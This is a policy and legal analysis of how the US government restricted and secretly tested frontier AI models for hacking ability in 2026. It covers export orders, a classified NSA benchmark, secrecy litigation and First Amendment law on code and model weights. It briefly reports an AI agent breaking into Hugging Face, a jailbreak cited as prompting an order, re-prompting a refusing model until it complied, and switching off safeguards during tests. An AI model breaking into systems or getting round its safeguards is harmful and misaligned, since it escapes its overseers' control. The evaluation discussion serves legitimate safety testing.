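Fable 5 was a hosted model, so the government needed to pressure only one company to get it shut down. It could never have shut down PGP that way, because PGP's users had their own copies.

That control harmed American users. The encryption rules had weakened their products, but in June 2026 American users, including the customer that sued, lost access to both models entirely because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users quickly enough.

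But the order did not cover alternatives. GPT-5.5 was still on sale, and anyone could download Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not have switched off. In this respect Kimi K2.7 was like PGP. The control on Fable 5 did not affect it, just as the control on Netscape's browser had not affected SSLeay.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this and two later releases, in Brazil and Japan, as responses to the order. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so at most the order affected when and how the company announced it. The senators wrote in their letter that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US sanctions roughly doubled after the shutdown, but a share price reflects investors' expectations more than customers' behavior.

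It is hard to tell how many customers the order drove away. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June and had other causes, such as price. The Anthropic order could have added to the growth by making American models seem unreliable, as 40-bit keys had made foreign encryption more attractive to European banks.

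If Anthropic and Stamos were right that only the Mythos models could carry out the most advanced attacks unaided, the order did restrict a capability that had no public substitute. But Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5 from the public before Lutnick wrote his letter, and most of the people who lost access on 12 June were defenders Anthropic had vetted. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match both models within months. The United States could then still switch off its own companies' models, but the capability that had worried it would be available elsewhere.

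## What does the US government now keep secret about its AI tests?

The US government keeps secret how it measures the hacking ability of AI models, and it refuses to publish the rules under which companies can submit models for testing. Both the tests and the rules come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order on Anthropic's models. By November, officials had released little beyond the text of the executive order.

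### The order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies, including NSA and the Treasury, 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

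The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the developer and government can together choose "trusted partners" to get the model early and help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the last month before public release. If a company planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could start testing it at the beginning of September.

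Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, he relied on export law instead. Conner (2026) nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

It's unclear whether the threshold is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is, but the order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. This may make little practical difference, since NSA could presumably classify a threshold produced by a classified process. The order lets officials share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't say how to decide what is appropriate.

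### A framework for invited companies

A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the agencies had met their deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Policymakers expected to see the framework because the order did not classify it, but the official said that some things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies could read the document but not scan or photograph it, so they have since had to work largely from memory.

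Some of those briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, few employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment that logs all access. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes sense for testing because later training can add abilities that an early version lacks.

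A month later, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model caused before its release. This gap had become more obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

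These accounts come from anonymous people recalling a document they could not copy, so some details may be wrong. Companies that were not invited know even less. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around a month of government testing, while a rival may learn about the testing late. However, Axios's sources expected that the framework would not cover many companies with less advanced models.

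The secrecy has critics on both the left and the right, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups told Trump that the framework "must be public".

### The exclusion of open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, as Axios reported on 4 August and Politico reported the next morning (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios's sources also said that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

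Excluding open-weight models makes some sense, because Chinese developers such as Moonshot would be unlikely to send their models to NSA before publishing them, so the reviews would mainly slow down American open-weight developers. But the time before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The framework gives the government an early look only at hosted models, which it can still act against after release, as it did when it got Fable 5 switched off three days after launch.

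NSA can still test open-weight models once they are public. The order's benchmarking process covers "AI models" in general, and the agency can download Kimi K2.7 without permission. Moussouris and other critics of the Fable order asked whether freely available models could already do the same things. NSA's results could help answer that question, but they would come from the classified process.

The administration has not explained why it made the exception. Axios noted that Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open-source AI, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. That suggests lobbying but does not show that Huang obtained the exception.

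### The lawsuit and the September accord

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary, but the action against Anthropic gave companies reason to doubt that they could safely refuse.

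The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but officials still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director said it had found 30 relevant records (60 pages) and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small website about AI, described the government's list.

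| Record | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | The privacy of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

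The national-security exemption applies to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The framework may have contained classified passages from the start, officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds were valid.

The list also shows that officials were naming partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the agencies finished the framework. The next day, Lutnick let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Some of the messages may well concern those models.

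At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those commitments concern how companies supervise themselves. Even after signing, the government did not open its own testing to scrutiny, since it refused to release the framework a month later.

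In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre, formerly called CAISI, tested Fable 5's safeguards. Outsiders who cannot repeat a test have to rely on the testers, so political pressure on the testers would do more damage than if the tests were public.

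### The case for each kind of secrecy

The government has good reason to keep its test items secret, since developers could train models on them if they were published. Some items might also contain unpatched flaws in real software, though nothing public confirms this. The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot check whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the answer key is correct. The government could allow some scrutiny without spoiling the test by publishing a few retired items and a general description of the rest. Secrecy cannot stop a foreign developer from writing its own tests and measuring its own model.

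The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer could avoid review by aiming to score just below it, but the review is voluntary, so the developer could also decline. Aiming below the threshold makes sense only if declining is risky, as Kessler suggested it was when he reminded companies of the "tools" his bureau could use against them. The more compulsory the review becomes in practice, the stronger this argument for secrecy gets, but companies also gain a stronger claim to know which models it covers.

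The testing procedure includes technical methods and administrative rules. NSA's methods for drawing out a model's hacking ability could help an attacker do the same, and a list of trusted partners could show spies where to look for an unreleased model. Knowing which office receives an application, or how long that office has to respond, seems much less useful to an attacker. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that letting only a few powerful people know the terms and criteria invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. Officials could answer much of that objection by publishing the administrative rules with the partners' names removed.

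Test results are the hardest case. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so attackers would have learned little from its overall score about which model to steal. Details of the attacks it performed best would be more useful to them.

A secret result can also be wrong without anyone outside noticing. If NSA's testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, they might clear a dangerous model. Sharing the result with the developer gives only a partial check, because a company has much more reason to dispute a score that makes its model look too dangerous than one that makes it look safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to government tests that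 nobody else can repeat.

Some critics don't want everything published. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which models it would test or when it would start, but accepted that the benchmark's secrecy might be partly unavoidable.

### How a secret result about Mythos became public

One classified result became public within days of the order. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he learned this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA.

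The Economist printed the remark on 14 June, and other outlets picked it up. *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, changed "our classified systems" to NSA systems and presented the words as a direct quotation from Rudd, although Warner had been relaying what Rudd told him. The article also said the claim helped explain the export order, but no public document connects the two.

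On 23 June an unnamed US official corrected Warner's account in an interview with the Associated Press. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos together, and it found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

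The difference matters because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The flaw may be in a part of the system the attacker can't reach, or another defence may block the attack. An attacker who gets in may still not reach anything valuable. A model that could enter almost every classified network unaided would be a national emergency, but one that finds a hundred flaws and can't use any of them is a helpful tool for defenders.

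| Version | What Mythos did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | "Broke into" the systems within hours | Almost all of "our" classified systems |
| Tom's Hardware, later in June | Broke in within hours | Almost all of NSA's classified systems |
| Unnamed official, 23 June | Found certain vulnerabilities within hours | Highly sensitive government systems |

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) repeated the official's distinction and stressed that this was an authorised exercise, not an outside breach. *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*, from the news site SAN, was a less successful correction. It explained that the NSA had reportedly run the test on its own networks, but still said Warner's comments suggested Mythos had "accessed" them.

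The official's account is more precise than Warner's, but the official did not say how many systems Mythos examined, how much access or human help it had, or whether it later managed to exploit any of the flaws. An official also has a reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks, and outsiders have no report to check either account against.

NSA could hardly have published a list of those weaknesses, but a short statement that Mythos had found flaws in an authorised test, and how many it had exploited, could have prevented much of the confusion without naming a single system. The Commerce Department and NSA did something similar in January 1996, disclosing that some foreign encryption programs were weaker than advertised without identifying them. In June 2026 the public had only the dramatic version for 12 days, including when the decision was made to impose export controls on Mythos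 5.

### How this resembles the secrecy of 1996

In 1996 Clinton kept the facts about foreign encryption out of public debate because disclosing them might reveal classified information. Trump's order treats the facts about AI hacking ability similarly. In both cases the policy depends on a technical measurement, and NSA has much of the evidence, which the people affected cannot examine. Exporters could not see why officials thought a German program was weak, just as outside researchers cannot see why NSA considers a model dangerous. Both orders include a clause saying they create no right to challenge this in court, but such clauses are routine in presidential orders.

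But Clinton's order removed the foreign-availability test, a legal protection that exporters would otherwise have had. Trump's order took away no comparable right, because Congress had never created a procedure for testing AI models. Clinton's secrecy also supported compulsory licensing, which Trump's order explicitly avoids. Companies that refused to cooperate in 1996 could not lawfully export strong encryption, but refusing to submit a model in 2026 breaks no rule in Trump's order. A company that refuses might still worry about receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

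The secrets also differ in who can discover them independently. In the 1990s, nobody outside the intelligence agencies could find out which foreign products NSA could read, and NSA would have been especially unwilling to tell the products' makers. An AI developer can test its own model and may also receive NSA's assessment. Outsiders can test the model too once it is on sale, but not in the weeks before release, when the government and its chosen partners may be the only people outside the company who know what the model can do.

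The rules were more open in 1996 than they are now. Clinton withheld the evidence about foreign products, and companies complained about private negotiations with NSA, but the Commerce Department published the licensing conditions in the Federal Register, where anyone could read them. The 2026 framework is seven pages long, and the companies that have read it were not allowed to keep a copy.

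## Would US courts let the government restrict AI findings and model weights?

The government can keep its own AI tests secret, but it would find it much harder to stop other people from publishing theirs. US courts would probably give strong protection to a private researcher's written report on an AI model, and somewhat weaker protection to the code that ran the tests. They are least likely to protect the model's weights, although no court has yet ruled on whether weights are protected.

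### Written reports

If the Commerce Department ordered a university team not to publish its measurements of how well a model writes attack code, the order would be a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about any scheme for classifying AI research. Their doubts about such a scheme's chances in court are more persuasive because they consider it sound policy.

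The main precedent is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The Defense Department had classified the papers before the *New York Times* obtained a copy, but classification alone did not stop the newspaper from printing them. The government had to ask the courts for an order, and the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher treat "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage as the test, but that phrase comes from two justices, and the Court as a whole said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying one.

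A test score could hardly justify a ban under this standard. A reader who learns that a model completed 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks knows which model to use or steal, but still has to carry out an attack. The government would have a better case against a report that printed working attack code for an unpatched flaw in hospital software. Even then, a judge could block only the code and allow publication of the rest.

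### The hydrogen-bomb article

The best precedent for a ban is *United States v. The Progressive*, from 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. A federal district court in Wisconsin blocked the article. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, then published a letter with similar material, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on the order.

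The judge in that case had good evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Officials could now point to Mythos, which found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. But that is a much stronger reason to keep the flaws secret than to hide the fact that a model can find them.

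In 1979 the government could also rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Outside nuclear research, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. NSA can therefore classify its own benchmark results, but not a score that the university team obtained with its own test. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research, but Congress would have to pass a new law.

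The way the case ended is also a problem for the government, because the order against *The Progressive* did not stop other people who had worked out similar things. Anyone could repeat the university team's test on an open-weight model, so a judge might reasonably ask what an order against the team would achieve.

Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. A law that restricts speech on a particular subject must pass "strict scrutiny", which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Mark and Scher think some AI rules could pass, and they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But the ban covered only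 people who worked with such a group or under its direction, not people who published independently, so the case is a poor guide to how courts would treat a researcher who posts a report publicly.

### People who have agreed to secrecy

A government tester with a security clearance has far fewer rights than the university team. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. He had published a book without that review, and the Court let the government take his profits, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. An NSA employee who signed a similar agreement could lose in court for publishing a report without review, even if it contained nothing dangerous.

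The government can also use the Espionage Act to prosecute someone who leaks classified results. According to Mark and Scher, such prosecutions are rare, at least in public, because a trial may force officials to confirm or reveal more secrets. Agencies often discipline the employee instead. A study they cite found only a few leak cases in the decades before 2009 and at least a dozen prosecutions during the Obama administration.

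Private contracts can restrict researchers too, because the First Amendment limits only the government. An AI company can require outside testers to agree not to publish their findings, and sue those who publish anyway. Such contracts could keep more findings unpublished than government orders do, since nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

A journalist who receives a leaked report has made no such promise. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed a recording of a phone call about a teachers' union's negotiations, even though someone else had intercepted the call illegally. The recording was not classified, however, and a court might give less protection to someone who disclosed an NSA document.

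### Test questions and evaluation code

Test questions in ordinary English should get much the same protection as a report. Code is harder to classify because a computer can run it. Courts treated encryption source code as speech in Bernstein's and Junger's cases, though only the Junger opinion is still in force. Since then, courts have often accepted that code can be speech but still upheld restrictions on it.

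| Court and year | What the code could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 2000 | Tell customers when to trade | The sellers had to register with a regulator |
| Second Circuit, 2001 | Unlock encrypted DVDs | The code was speech, but the court upheld the ban on distributing it |
| D.C. Circuit, 2022 | Get round digital locks | The government conceded that code can be speech and still won |
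| Third Circuit, 2026 | Help a 3D printer make a gun | The publisher had not shown that its files were expressive |

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, sometimes protects what a program communicates to its user, and covers code that one programmer shows another. Because the ban was aimed at what the DVD code could do, the court applied the same fairly lenient test that the Sixth Circuit had chosen for Junger and upheld the ban.

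The gun case arose from the arms-export rules that Bernstein had challenged. Blackman, one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, writes in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the State Department ordered the company's founder, Cody Wilson, to take down his files after he made the first 3D-printed gun. The federal dispute was settled, but New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. That November the state made it a crime to give such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers.

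In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion (Krause 2026) holds that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses, or means to use, for expression. A publisher has to show how people use the particular code to communicate. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys.

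Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score because people never use a score for a purely functional purpose. She also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but the Constitution does not protect the kick.

Under her approach, a publisher in the Third Circuit has to show that its code is expressive before the government has to justify restricting it. In Junger's case, by contrast, the court accepted that source code was speech and sent the case back to determine whether the government could justify its rules.

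Krause did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech, because Defense Distributed had listed its file formats without explaining which files could run a printer or what ideas they conveyed. It had also turned down a chance to add this information. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treats the defeat as partly good news for technology companies, because the court accepted that some code is protected.

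A federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's test two weeks after the ruling, according to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed argues that the test forces people with unfamiliar technology to give something like expert evidence before a court will consider their rights. That is a fair concern for a hobbyist without a lawyer, but it is less convincing from Defense Distributed, which declined to describe its own files.

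Most evaluation code should pass Krause's test. Researchers publish it so that colleagues can see how they prompted the model and counted its successes, and repeat the experiment. The government would then struggle to justify a ban on a program that only measures what a model can do. It would have a stronger case against a tool that automatically removes a model's safeguards. Krause wrote that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, and *Corley* shows that the government might be able to restrict the safeguard-removal tool even if a court treats it as speech.

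### Does anyone read model weights?

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the fullest argument against First Amendment protection for weights. It responds to a letter led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. In its own comments, CDT (2024) had said more cautiously that the government might need to tailor any limits on open models to the First Amendment.

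Rozenshtein notes that Bernstein won because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. He compares the code for a toy AI model with the model's weights, which are a list of numbers. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean, and a real model has billions of them. People mainly use weights to run the model, so he concludes that publishing them is closer to handing over a machine than to making a statement.

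In his view, sharing weights does not become speech just because people can learn something from them. People can learn how a padlock works by taking one apart, but that does not make selling padlocks speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them.

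Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and so do Mark and Scher. The comparison supports their arguments less than they suggest. Mark and Scher write that the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to protect object code, but Judge Fletcher left that question open. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that object code can be speech when one programmer shows it to another.

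Some researchers do study weights, using software to trace which parts of a model respond to a particular idea. Rozenshtein acknowledges that "sophisticated computational analysis" can reveal something about how a model works. A scientist might publish a small model with a paper so that colleagues can check a claim about its inner workings. The weights would then be scientific evidence, and the scientist could make a respectable case under Krause's test.

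A company that releases a chatbot for businesses to run would find this much harder. Most of its customers will never look at the weights, and the company does not expect them to. Rozenshtein's argument is therefore a convincing reply to the claim that all weights are speech, but it does not rule out protection for weights that researchers share with each other.

Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone released weights mainly to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the message. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players. Rozenshtein does not think this second argument helps most users, because they never see the weights of the models they use.

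### The case for protecting AI models

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, says that code is still speech. In its response to the June export order on Anthropic's models, EFF argues that activists, innovators and ordinary users need AI tools to communicate, so restricting access raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It accepts that AI raises new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

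EFF infers a right to use a tool from the right to publish code without enough support. The judges who sided with Bernstein and Junger relied on what programmers express in code, and Fletcher's remarks about ordinary users of encryption were not part of her holding. EFF also does not discuss weights separately, so it does not answer Rozenshtein's main point.

EFF also argues that the government may not punish a company for its public statements. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. EFF suspects that the export order was another punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal of the Pentagon's demands. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's own measures against the company. In November 2026, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that a California court had found one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be unconstitutional retaliation, while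 a federal appeals court had upheld a parallel one. To challenge the export order, Anthropic would also have to answer the government's claim that a jailbreak prompted it.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. His best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The mail at issue was a Chinese magazine, *Peking Review*. An American who wanted to download a Chinese open-weight model could make a similar argument, even if the model's developer had no First Amendment rights.

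Barthold also compares AI companies to newspaper editors, because the companies choose the training data and decide which answers a model should avoid. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they select and rank posts. He acknowledges that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the ruling.

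Both of Barthold's arguments mainly concern a model's answers. They would be a good defence against a law that banned chatbots from criticising the president, but a weaker one against a ban on distributing weights if people could still question the same model online. They become stronger if no hosted version exists, or if the government can have one switched off as quickly as Fable 5 was. A Lawfare contributor goes further and argues that rules on large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny.

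Not all judges have accepted even the claim about answers. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, saying the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The case settled before a higher court could review her decision. Barthold thinks she was plainly wrong. He also criticises the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on TikTok, which upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. That ruling suggests that a right to receive information may not defeat a national-security argument.

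### Would a ban on weights also block research?

A ban on weights would leave researchers free to publish papers, training code and test results, but some experiments need the weights. Outsiders usually cannot look inside a hosted model, or train it further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. An August 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) stresses that anyone can inspect and modify an open-weight model. This is correct, although companies that profit from open models have an interest in saying so.

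However, scientists can lose access to research material without losing the right to speak. Limits on who may handle dangerous viruses also prevent some experiments, but scientists can still write about those viruses. The constitutional objection is strongest where the weights are part of what a scientist is trying to communicate. The government could weaken that objection by letting qualified researchers share restricted models, as Lutnick let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5.

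Congress could also require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this even if they treated models as speech, if officials had clear standards, decided promptly, had to justify a refusal and were subject to judicial review. Courts would not insist on these safeguards if they found the rules neutral about content. Mark and Scher admit that such a finding is uncertain, because a test of whether a language model gives instructions for making a biological weapon has to examine the content of its answers.

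Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably not meet those conditions. It imposed a licence requirement on one company without explaining why, so nobody could tell what Anthropic had to do to get a licence. This matters under the First Amendment only if a court accepts that the models, or people's use of them, count as speech.

The Commerce Department exempted published weights from its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule for a practical reason, and has not conceded that it must exempt them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department as saying that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The post also claims that restraints on publishing code face strict scrutiny, but this overstates the law, since *Junger* and *Corley* both applied the more lenient test.

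### What remains untested

No US court has decided whether model weights are speech, or whether the government can stop a private researcher from publishing an AI evaluation. Legion's lawsuit over the Anthropic order ended too soon to help. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers First Amendment questions the most important legal ones in AI and asks who outside the AI companies could bring a case. The gun litigation offers one possible answer, because the plaintiffs include a group whose members want to receive the files. Researchers who wanted to study a restricted model could try the same approach.

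The Supreme Court may soon settle part of the dispute over code. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the Court asked New Jersey for a response in September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. If it does, it could decide whether publishers must prove that their code is expressive before the government has to justify a restriction. It could still leave open how that rule applies to model weights, which are files of numbers that people can study but mostly just run.

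All of this is US law, so a researcher in Britain or China cannot invoke the First Amendment against their own government. An American court also could not easily stop them from publishing the same findings abroad.

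## How far does the comparison between encryption and AI evaluation knowledge hold?

The comparison is strongest for the test scores of AI models already on sale, because outsiders can measure those themselves, much as foreign programmers could write their own encryption from published algorithms. It is weakest for the weights of closed models, which very few organisations could recreate, and for working attack code, which mainly helps attackers and loses its value once people install a patch. Other evaluation knowledge falls in between, and how long it is worth hiding depends largely on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears.

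### Four tests for a secret

Whether secrecy makes sense depends on who already has the information, how hard it would be for someone else to recreate, whether its holders can keep it from others, and whether defenders need it. In the 1990s, all four factors weighed against keeping encryption algorithms secret. Libraries held descriptions of the algorithms, and nobody could take them back. Eric Young turned those descriptions into working software within a few months, and businesses needed that software to protect themselves.

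The table applies the same tests to each kind of evaluation knowledge, with model weights for comparison.

| Item | Who already has it? | What would it cost to recreate? | Can the holders keep others out? | Do defenders need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | The testers, though similar public ones exist | Some expert work | Yes, until publication | Rarely |
| Methods for drawing out ability | Many testers know the basic ones | Little for the basic ones | Only from the best methods | Yes, to test models properly |
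| Scores | Anyone who has run a similar test | Little for a released model | Mainly before release | Yes |
| Thresholds | Whoever set them | Experiments alone can't reveal them | Yes | Developers do, other defenders hardly |
| Attack code | Whoever ran the test | It depends on the flaw | Until someone else finds the flaw | They need the repair more than the code |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Whoever found them | Often little | Only for a while | The developer does |
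| Closed weights | The developer | Scarce chips and a great deal of money | Yes, unless someone steals them | They can use the hosted model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing | No | Often useful |

Evaluation scores are cheap to reproduce. In "The Last Ones", a test used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One long run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI averages ten runs, so someone with a similar test network could repeat the measurement for about $850 with Claude or $12 with DeepSeek.

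Building the network takes expertise, but outsiders can also use public tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The British and American governments used it in their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which they published while NSA was keeping its own benchmark classified.

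Outsiders can't reproduce every score, however. The two governments switched off the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do at their best, but an ordinary customer can test a model only with its safeguards on. NSA may therefore know things about a hosted model that outsiders would struggle to discover, which was rarely true of a published algorithm.

Keeping test items secret does defenders little harm, but publishing them doesn't always spoil a test. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could work out where people lived from a public collection of tweets from 2010. To check whether the models had memorised the collection, it also gave them the pseudonyms of 185 users without the tweets. No model did better than always guessing New York. Such a check is harder for hacking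 tasks, where a model may have learned the trick behind an exercise without remembering the exercise.

Testers also publish most of their ordinary methods. AISI describes how many attempts it allows and how much text a model may process per attempt. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI asked again a few times until the model complied. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance, so there may well be better methods that only a few laboratories know. If those laboratories keep them secret, outside testers will tend to judge dangerous models too leniently.

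The government chooses the threshold, so nobody can discover it by running their own tests. But a company that submits several models could narrow it down by seeing which ones the government counts as covered.

Attack code is a better candidate for secrecy. The owner of a vulnerable program needs to know where the flaw is and how to repair it, while most users need only the repair. But until the flaw is repaired, other people may find it with their own models.

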